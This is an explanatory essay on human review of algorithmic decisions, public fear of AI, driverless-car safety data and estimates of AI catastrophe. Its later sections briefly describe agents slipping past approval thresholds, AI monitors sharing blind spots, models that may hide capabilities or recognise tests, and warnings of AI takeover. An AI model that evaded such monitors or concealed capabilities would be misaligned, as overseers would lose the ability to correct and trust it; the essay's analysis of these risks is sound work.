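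If staff will use the algorithm, the report must also contain evidence that they can oversee it. Green suggests testing laypeople first, because those experiments are quick and cheap, and then the professionals who would do the job. The agency must also plan how to monitor them after launch. In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and must win approval through a process that includes the public.

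Convincingly testing how well reviewers and a system perform together takes a lot of work. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reviewers raise accuracy from 90% to 93%, an office needs about 1,350 claims decided with reviewers and another 1,350 decided without them, if the two groups contain different claims. At six minutes each, the reviewed claims take 135 hours, and someone must also establish the correct answer for all 2,700.

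Delay also harms claimants if the tool is better than current practice, because they keep suffering the existing staff's mistakes while the agency runs its tests. Green's procedure does not require those staff to pass a similar test.

### Who checks the agency?

Testing before launch can stop a poor tool. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators in major economies, describes a large bank that postponed a machine-learning model for its trading business because it did not consistently outperform the model already in use. The bank had good reason to test carefully, since it would have lost its own money on a bad model. A benefits agency that wrongly stops payments saves money unless the claimants appeal, so it has less reason to look hard for errors when it tests its own system.

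Green's second stage is meant to counter this, but public participation may be limited. People who depend on housing support have little time to read technical reports, while vendors have staff to read them.

Outside experts can't help much if they have no power over the algorithm. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and according to the EDPS about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

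The EDPS presents principles by Laux that start from distrust of the overseers. Among other things, auditors should serve limited terms or rotate, several people should decide together, agencies should publish their test results, and people affected should be able to go to court. These rules make it harder for an agency to approve its own system quietly. They also take money and time, and an auditor may have to leave just as she begins to understand the tool.

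Auditors could use the EDPS's list of twelve false assumptions as a checklist. Two concern the technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand over atypical cases. Seven concern how people and systems interact:

- Automation does not influence human judgement.
- A decision is not automated if a person supervises it.
- Reviewers have real authority.
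- They have the means to override.
- People and machines work better together.
- Explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for a system's defects.

The last three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have intentions that fit the role.

The EDPS illustrates each assumption with a failure. In Poland, for example, employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories. But they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The EDPS chose these cases because they were failures, so they show that an assumption can be false but not how often it is.

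Auditors also need to check whether reviewers' decisions are correct, not just how often they agree with the system. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have been rubber-stamping, or the tool may usually have been right. To find out, auditors would have to establish the correct decision in a random sample of cases, including those where the officers agreed with the tool. The FSB likewise wants firms to investigate staff who approve everything and staff who constantly override the system.

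### Relaxing review in stages

Audits can also gradually replace review of each case. Suppose a regulator allows an AI to prescribe acne creams from a short list. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

Reviewing the first 100 patients uses the physician's time when the least is known about the system, and she doesn't have to watch indefinitely for rare mistakes. But even if she finds no errors among them, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), or 6% if she catches only half of the errors. If she finds none in 500 patients, those limits fall to 0.6% and 1.2%. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of occurring among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance among the first 500.

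That may be enough for acne creams from a short list. An agency that used the same schedule for benefits or stronger drugs would need larger numbers, and it should make each step depend on the measured error rate as well as the number of patients. It should also return to the first stage after a major change to the model, because the earlier results would come from a different system.

The EDPS points out that reviewers who check a sample of decisions find errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and that the sample can miss errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose an office checks 50 claims a week, and 5% of its claimants belong to a group for which the algorithm is wrong 20% of the time. On average, the sample will include two or three claims from that group, and the office will find an error among them only about every other week. It would find such errors faster by sampling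 more claims from groups and situations in which it suspects them.

### When there are too many decisions to approve

Financial regulators have begun to doubt human review of each decision for a more practical reason. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, reported in February that industry participants had warned the Bank of England that such review was failing as the use of AI grew. Firms have a financial interest in this claim because they would save money with fewer reviewers, but officials have since voiced similar doubts. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank and the FSB thought retaining overall accountability was more important than having a human review each decision.

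In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic". In a consultation report the same month, the FSB called it a misconception that human involvement ensures effective oversight. The FSB released its guidance on 16 October, according to *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026).

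These doubts mostly concern *agents*, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. The FSB notes that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and can make a mistake at any of them. If an agent takes 300 steps, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 26%. A person who took 30 seconds to approve each step would need two and a half hours, nearly all of it for steps that were fine, and might still miss a harmful plan made up of steps that each look harmless.

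The FSB's draft still lists human approval of every decision as an option when accuracy matters more than speed, with health insurance claims as its example. Benefit refusals are similar, since a caseworker has time to consider each refusal. But the evidence on overrides gives little reason to assume that a caseworker's approval will make the decision more accurate.

Another option is for people to approve the rules that govern decisions. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, one large bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An agent proposes detection rules, and the bank's analysts approve each new rule before it takes effect. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% from one year to the next, though that doesn't show how much the analysts' approval contributed. A benefits office could have its experts examine the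 threshold for stopping payments instead of confirming each stop. But a bad rule they missed would affect every claim it covered.

The FSB suggests limiting which data and tools agents can use, requiring approval for high-risk actions and for payments above a set value, and keeping a switch that stops them. An agent could still do damage through many payments below the threshold. The FSB also expects firms to use AI to monitor AI as the number of agents grows, but a monitor built on a similar model may overlook the same mistakes. Firms and individuals would remain accountable even when machines did most of the monitoring. Individuals who can't restrict an agent or shut it down would be held responsible for actions they had no practical way to prevent.

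## What makes AI frightening to the public?

People are most likely to want a human to decide when they could lose something. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults. In the survey, 26% would let AI translate for a patient on its own, and another 52% would accept it if a person did a final review. Only 5% would let AI decide health insurance claims alone, and 46% wanted it to play no part. Benefit claims are much like insurance claims, so it is understandable that legislators require a caseworker to review the algorithm's output before a decision letter goes out. But these answers don't show what people are afraid of, and a caseworker can calm only some fears.

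### General unease and particular fears

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the share who are more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, while only 9% are more excited. Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely used, and the share has barely changed since.

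Elsewhere people are more evenly divided. In Ipsos' 2025 survey of 30 countries, *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, 53% said AI products made them nervous and 52% said they were excited about them. Excitement tended to be highest in countries where most people expected AI to help the economy, such as Thailand and Indonesia. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59% in a year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

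General attitudes to AI can also shift quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who viewed AI favourably rose from 42% to 46% in the month to early October, while the share who viewed it unfavourably fell from 51% to 45%. Such a fast change probably reflects the news, or chance, more than considered judgement.

People often express more worry when asked about particular harms than when asked Pew's general question. In a 2025 Pew report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 78% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about people using AI to impersonate others, 56% about job losses, and 55% about bias in AI decisions. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that 71% now expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier.

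Loss of control worries people too. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the figure. The figure doesn't show how likely people think such a disaster is, since someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be very concerned.

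### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr concluded from accident and spending data that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those they don't. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested such ideas by asking people to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on a set of scales. This approach became the *psychometric* study of risk.

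*Perception of Occupational and Environmental Risks and Hazards among Mineworkers*, which uses the same method, lists nine characteristics, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, how well science understands it and how severe the consequences are. Researchers average the ratings for each hazard and look for scales that rise and fall together. If the hazards people rate as uncontrollable are usually also rated as deadly, a single score can represent both scales.

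Two such scores summarise most of the ratings. According to *Effect of social media use on food safety risk perception*, the first, *dread risk*, combines lack of control, a feeling of dread and fatal consequences. The second, *unknown risk*, combines newness, poor scientific understanding and delayed effects. Dread risk better predicts how risky people consider a hazard and how strictly they want the government to regulate it.

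The number of deaths in an ordinary year predicts fear less well. In a follow-up study, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 hazards, although they estimated that it caused the fewest deaths in an ordinary year. They were thinking of a disaster, in which they expected roughly a hundred times as many deaths as in an ordinary year.

These results describe average ratings of hazards. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that the same scales explain much less of why one person fears a hazard more than another person does.

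AI has several features that make people dread a hazard. Many people think it could cause a catastrophe, and a benefits claimant can neither refuse nor control the algorithm that assesses her claim. *High impact low probability events* adds an unfair distribution of risks and benefits to these features. A fraud detection algorithm has this feature too, because the agency saves money by using it, while an honest claimant loses her rent money if it wrongly flags her.

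### Which tasks do people want to keep from AI?

Recent studies have tended to examine AI's uses separately, because a single dread score would average uses as different as weather forecasting and prison sentencing. Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, asked 923 people in German-speaking Switzerland about 17 tasks. For each task, participants moved a slider between "100% human" and "100% AI" and rated how objective the task was and how much risk an error would carry. The table shows average ratings out of 100 for eight of the tasks.

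| Task | Preferred share of AI | Objectivity | Risk from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 67 | 59 | 40 |
| Making a weather forecast | 62 | 63 | 41 |
| Determining creditworthiness | 41 | 62 | 56 |
| Composing a song | 33 | 33 | 25 |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 33 | 65 | 72 |
| Driving a car | 28 | 60 | 71 |
| Selecting a job candidate | 26 | 52 | 53 |
| Delivering a court judgment | 22 | 63 | 71 |

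A regression on the averages for all 17 tasks shows that both ratings matter. Among tasks that people considered equally objective, those rated 10 points riskier got about 7 points less AI. Among equally risky tasks, those rated 10 points more objective got about 11 points more. (The paper's abstract gives the effect of objectivity the wrong way round.)

Risk and objectivity ratings together explain only about half of the differences between tasks. Participants considered court judgments as objective as weather forecasts, and the higher risk of court judgments accounts for only about half of the 40-point gap between the two. Participants wanted less AI than risk and objectivity predict in all five tasks where it would assess a person: judging a court case, choosing a job candidate, rating creditworthiness and marking two kinds of school exam. Seventeen task averages are too few to prove much,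 but the pattern suggests that people particularly dislike having a machine judge them. Even for court judgments, though, only 24% of participants wanted no AI at all.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* also adapts the psychometric method, using ratings by 1,100 people in Germany of 71 statements about what AI might do in future. Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks*, reports that people's overall judgements depended more on how useful they expected AI to be than on fear of harm.

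People may not judge a technology's risks and benefits separately, though. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that people tend to see useful technologies as safer. In a 2000 experiment, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues told participants only about a technology's benefits, and the participants then rated its risks lower. Their overall feeling about the technology apparently shaped both ratings. A claimant who gains nothing from a fraud algorithm may therefore think it more dangerous than the officials who rely on it do.

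### Vivid cases and terrible outcomes

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman read out lists with slightly fewer names of one sex, but those names were more famous. About 80 of 99 participants wrongly thought the lists had more names of the sex with the famous names. Similarly, a wrongful arrest that makes the news may seem more typical of AI than thousands of unreported routine decisions. Professionals are susceptible too, as the bail judges showed when they jailed more people after a shocking case.

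In three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and UK, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how dramatic stories about AI affect people's fears, according to DIZH, a Zurich digitalisation initiative. Headlines about AI threatening humanity made participants more afraid of catastrophe, but participants remained more worried about immediate harms such as job losses and discrimination. The University of Zurich stresses that the warnings did not distract them from these harms. Vivid stories can therefore add to fear of AI, but they don't explain most of it.

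People may also give little weight to an outcome's probability when the outcome is terrible enough. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked participants how much they would pay to avoid different risks. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful electric shock, the typical participant would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%.

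The payments were hypothetical, and nobody has shown that fear of AI works in the same way. If it does, proof that a system rarely makes disastrous mistakes would do little to calm people, but a promise that a person will be there to stop them might do more.

### Why the same decision seems worse from a machine

People can react more strongly to a machine's mistake than to the same mistake by a person. Peng Liu, Yong Du and Zhigang Xu gave 1,267 participants descriptions of traffic crashes that differed in whether the car drove itself. In *Machines versus humans* (2019), they report that participants tended to judge a crash as more severe if it involved a self-driving car, even when someone else had caused it. They attributed this to people's existing negative feelings about such cars.

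This reaction isn't universal. In a study by Germann and Merkle, cited by Michel and Siegrist, participants choosing between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm did not lose confidence in the algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, perhaps because they cared mainly about returns. In Awad's experiment on shared control of a car, participants blamed the machine less than the driver when both had made errors.

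People also object to machines making moral decisions, even without an error. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reports nine studies of driving, legal, medical and military decisions. Participants preferred that a person decide, even when the machine's decision turned out well. This aversion was linked to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. It weakened when the machine only advised a person, but Bigman and Gray found it hard to eliminate.

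People may also expect a machine to overlook whatever is unusual about them. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment and told them it was equally accurate whether performed by a physician or a computer. About 40% signed up for the physician and about a quarter for the computer. In further experiments, resistance to AI was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when participants considered care for someone else, or when the AI only supported a physician who made the decision.

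That last result is direct evidence that a human final decision reassures people. Their fear is partly justified, as the case of the neighbour's threats showed, but a caseworker who sees only the algorithm's file may ease that fear without removing its cause.

### How safe must a driverless car be?

Research on driverless cars gives an idea of how much better than people a machine may have to be before the public accepts it. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Run Yang and Xu asked 499 people in China whether they would accept a stated level of traffic risk. Some participants were told the risk came from human drivers, and others that it came from self-driving cars. The researchers compared the risk levels that the same share of each group would accept.

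Survey participants said they would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. If human drivers killed 100 people over some distance, a driverless fleet could kill only 20 to 25. A fleet that killed 50 would fail this standard even though it halved deaths. Half of the participants hoped traffic risk would fall to about a hundredth of its current level. People who can hail a driverless taxi may accept one that is less safe than they said they required.

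Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found similarly extreme demands in three studies with 4,566 participants (*How safe is safe enough?*, 2021). They attribute these demands partly to algorithm aversion and partly to most drivers' belief that they are better than average. Suppose a driver thinks she crashes half as often as average, and a self-driving car crashes 30% less often than average. For every 100 crashes the average driver has, she would expect to have 50 and the car to have 70, so she would think that letting the car drive raises her risk by 40%.

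Overconfidence of this kind would lead her to reject the car even if she felt no dread. It would not explain why someone wants a caseworker rather than an algorithm to decide her benefit claim, because she could not decide it herself either way.

### When people prefer an algorithm

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite of algorithm aversion in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). Participants estimated a quantity, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. The researchers measured how far they moved:

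weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 60 kilograms, is advised 80 and settles on 70 has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. In the first experiment, all participants received the same advice, but those who thought it came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, while those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30. The preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and forecasting experts relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did.

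Logg's result is compatible with the evidence of aversion. Her participants answered questions with one correct numerical answer, had not watched the algorithm fail and risked little if it was wrong. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found in 2019 that people trusted algorithms more than qualified humans for tasks such as weather forecasting and giving directions, but less for tasks they considered subjective. Claimants may therefore accept an algorithm that adds up their income more readily than one that decides whether they had a good reason to leave home.

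A little control can make people more willing to use an algorithm. In a 2018 follow-up to their work on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants adjust a model's forecasts. These participants were much more likely to choose the model, and the size of the adjustments they were allowed to make mattered little. The power to override an algorithm may reassure a reviewer in the same way, even if she rarely uses it.

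American polls don't show fear of AI falling overall as people become more familiar with it through daily use. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Yet 64% thought AI would undermine people's sense of purpose, and Pew's measure of concern did not fall. Among users, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers.

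Younger and older adults' views of AI in health care have moved in opposite directions. Yam and colleagues report that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to make patients' health worse rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. Over the same period, the share of people aged 65 and over who expect it to improve health rose by 8 points. Using AI seems to replace vague impressions with specific ones, and the specific ones can be worse if a young person sees AI as a competitor for her first job.

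### The machine or the people who control it?

In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% trusted neither main party to handle AI well. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, which is hard to achieve if people don't trust the humans who would control it.

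In a survey, Michel and Siegrist found that people tended to trust AI more if they believed AI providers' information and trusted the authorities to regulate AI and punish its misuse. Those who trusted AI also wanted it to do more. The survey can't establish which attitude came first, since someone who likes AI may think well of its regulators for that reason.

Distrust of owners can't fully explain the fear, however. Longoni's students turned down the computer even though the same people offered both kinds of assessment, and Bigman and Gray's participants objected to machines without hearing about any company. The experiments suggest that people dislike some machine decisions whoever is in charge, particularly moral decisions and decisions about themselves. The polls suggest that most people who fear large-scale harm worry at least as much about the people behind the system as about the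 system itself.

Human reviewers do more to address the fear of being judged by a machine than the fear of the agency using it. Reviewers can think, feel and listen if they have time, but they work for the agency that chose the algorithm. A claimant who believes the agency wants to cut her payment has little reason to feel safer because one of its employees signed the decision letter.

Distrust of that kind is hard to repair. In 1993 Slovic reported a study in which 103 students rated how hypothetical news about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news generally reduced trust far more than good news increased it. The only change that raised trust substantially was giving a board of local citizens and environmentalists the legal power to shut the plant down.

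## How does public fear compare with the risks?

To judge whether claimants fear its algorithm too much, a benefits office needs the rate at which the algorithm wrongly stops payments, such as the number per 1,000 claims, and not just the total. It also needs a baseline, such as how often caseworkers make the same mistake, and a severity scale, because a payment that arrives two days late is not as bad as an eviction.

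Comparing crash rates that use different units can make a technology look more dangerous than it is. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. If a company's car also crashes once in 100 miles, it is as safe as those two, but it will seem twice as dangerous if its rate is compared with one crash per 200 miles.

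### Nuclear power and coal

League of Women Voters members and students in the same study both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 hazards. Members of a business and service club put it eighth, and fifteen professional risk assessors put it 20th. The assessors ranked X-rays 7th and non-nuclear electricity 9th, while the League ranked them 22nd and 18th. Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, reports that later surveys kept finding the same pattern. The public considers nuclear power and nuclear waste very risky and worries much less about medical X-rays and natural radon gas. Most radiation experts worry less than the public about nuclear power and waste, and more about X-rays and radon.

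The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the three lay groups, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.62. But the League's members were thinking of a possible disaster, and they disagreed with the experts largely about how much that possibility should count, which the yearly death toll doesn't settle.

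Deaths per unit of energy suggest that nuclear power is less risky than other electricity, the opposite of the League's ranking. In Hannah Ritchie's compilation for the website Our World in Data, coal causes about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, gas 2.8 and nuclear power 0.03. These figures include deaths from air pollution, and the nuclear figure includes deaths from the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents. Researchers dispute how many people Chernobyl killed, but even if the nuclear figure were 50 times too low, the corrected figure would still be below the one for gas.

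### Driverless taxis

No AI system has such a long record, but driverless taxis have the best one so far. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77), and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone (about 3 in total instead of 58).

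Waymo built the human baseline from police-reported crashes and mileage in the areas where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It gave more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police.

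These choices are reasonable, and the result doesn't depend entirely on them. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, and leaving it out lowers the reduction to 73%. With both changes, the reduction is still about 60%. The figure for serious injuries is less reliable, because Waymo uses police reports to identify these crashes and classifies a crash as "unknown" until it has the report.

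The baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That suits a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, but a careful, sober driver can't use it to judge whether she would be safer in one. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Waymo benefits from these results, but outsiders can recalculate them from the crash reports it must file with the federal regulator and the mileage it publishes. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police. Only 64 driverless crashes were of the second kind, and the researchers had to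 judge which ones qualified. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The institute couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't disclose their mileage.

Waymo's cars may already be as safe as people say they require. Participants in Liu's Chinese survey would tolerate self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers. By Waymo's figures, its cars are 5.6 times as safe in terms of injury crashes, or 3.8 times without correcting for unreported crashes.

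But the figures cover only the roads where the cars have driven, which Quartz (2026) notes are urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country. It also issued two safety recalls and still had no fix for one of them at the end of November, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

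A freeway ban can be reasonable even when a fleet's crash rate is low. A car that drives into a closed road without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury count, but the rest of the fleet may have the same fault. A regulator therefore has good reason to act before the fault shows up in the crash data.

Waymo's record also matters for the debate about human final decisions, because no person approves its cars' decisions. Remote staff can give a car information when it meets something unusual, but the software does the driving. IIHS contrasts this with partly automated cars, whose drivers must be ready to take over at any moment. It warns that the monotony of supervising wears down drivers' attention and that many trust the technology too much. IIHS doesn't compare crash rates for the two arrangements, but having a driver ready to take over may reassure people more than it protects them.

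### How much evidence do rare harms need?

Waymo doesn't report a separate rate for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. The number of miles needed follows from a short calculation. If a fleet causes deaths independently at a rate of *p* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is about e^(−*pn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

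e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A company needs 300 million miles without a death to show that its fleet kills no more than one person per 100 million miles, roughly the American average for human drivers. Waymo's 271 million miles would fall slightly short even if none of its crashes had been fatal. A single death raises the requirement to about 474 million miles. Waymo also pools the miles driven by all its software versions, although a new version could in principle be more dangerous than the old one.

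The bound is the highest death rate that the evidence can't rule out, not an estimate of how dangerous the fleet is. After 10 million miles without a death, the true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to 30 deaths per 100 million miles.

The same reasoning is of almost no use for estimating the risk of a catastrophe. AI has not caused a global catastrophe in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the chance had been the same every year, that record would rule out only an annual risk above about 53%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and AI systems change greatly within a single year.

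### Estimates of catastrophe

Estimates of whether AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity therefore come from judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and specialists in AI. In a survey the following year, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave estimates. More recently, a senior safety researcher at one of the two largest AI companies publicly put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than one in ten, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that apply to the period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts.

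| Who | Outcome | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| Company safety researcher, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | More than 10% |
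| AI Futures Project | Catastrophe | If companies must first show that their systems are safe | 40% |
| AI Futures Project | Catastrophe | If development goes at full speed | 75% |

The estimates vary partly because the questions define disaster differently, cover different periods and include different assumptions about what will happen first. But the first two rows are answers to the same question, and they differ by a factor of eight. Multiplying each of these two estimates by the world's eight billion people and spreading the result over the years to 2100 gives an expected number of deaths a year. It is about 390,000 for the superforecasters, a third of the number who die on the world's roads, and about 3.1 million for the specialists, more than twice the number of road deaths.

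People who answer a survey may also be unusually worried. In the 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If worried researchers were three times as likely as others to take part, a result of 40% would mean that about 18% of the field held that view, which is still a lot of researchers. An effect that large seems unlikely, because the organisers presented the survey as being about progress in AI.

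Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, has become more alarmed. In September he warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He gave no number for "high", so his warning is hard to place in the table.

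One AI company's own assessment is much less alarming. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend, as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

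In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this assessment for the evaluation group METR. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of their training or the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on what Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions. In November, after seeing much more of the company's data, METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automating AI research,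 but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's conclusions are compatible with Christiano's warning because METR assessed the models that existed in July, while Christiano was talking about the next three years. If the risk is low mainly because models can't yet do enough damage, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too.

### Are the estimates worth anything?

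In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction and no established theory for predicting it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check whether they are good at judging events that have never happened.

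The table shows how serious this last problem is. Superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe, and specialists gave it 97%. If that happens, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

Mathematical models don't remove the problem. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates how the danger changes month by month during rapid AI development, but it scales that danger to match the AI Futures Project's 75% estimate. The model shows what follows from that estimate but provides no evidence for it.

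Researchers also disagree about how such a catastrophe would happen. One much-discussed route is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then does the same. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about how this would turn out. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who disagreed about the risks, the timing and whether recursive self-improvement is possible at all.

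These objections are good reasons not to treat 3% or 75% as a measurement, but they don't justify treating the risk as zero, since someone who thinks there is no basis for saying 3% has no better basis for saying 0%. A government still has to permit or restrict the technology. It can also learn from evidence that doesn't yield a probability, such as whether a company's tests would reveal a dangerous model.

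### Who has predicted AI best?

Forecasts of AI's progress are easier to check than forecasts of disaster. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

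Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed 100 billion by July. Experts also made large mistakes. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

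Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the best score on a hard mathematics benchmark was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. The median was also reasonably close on most other tests, but it was 20 points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills. Todd adds that most forecasters rightly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

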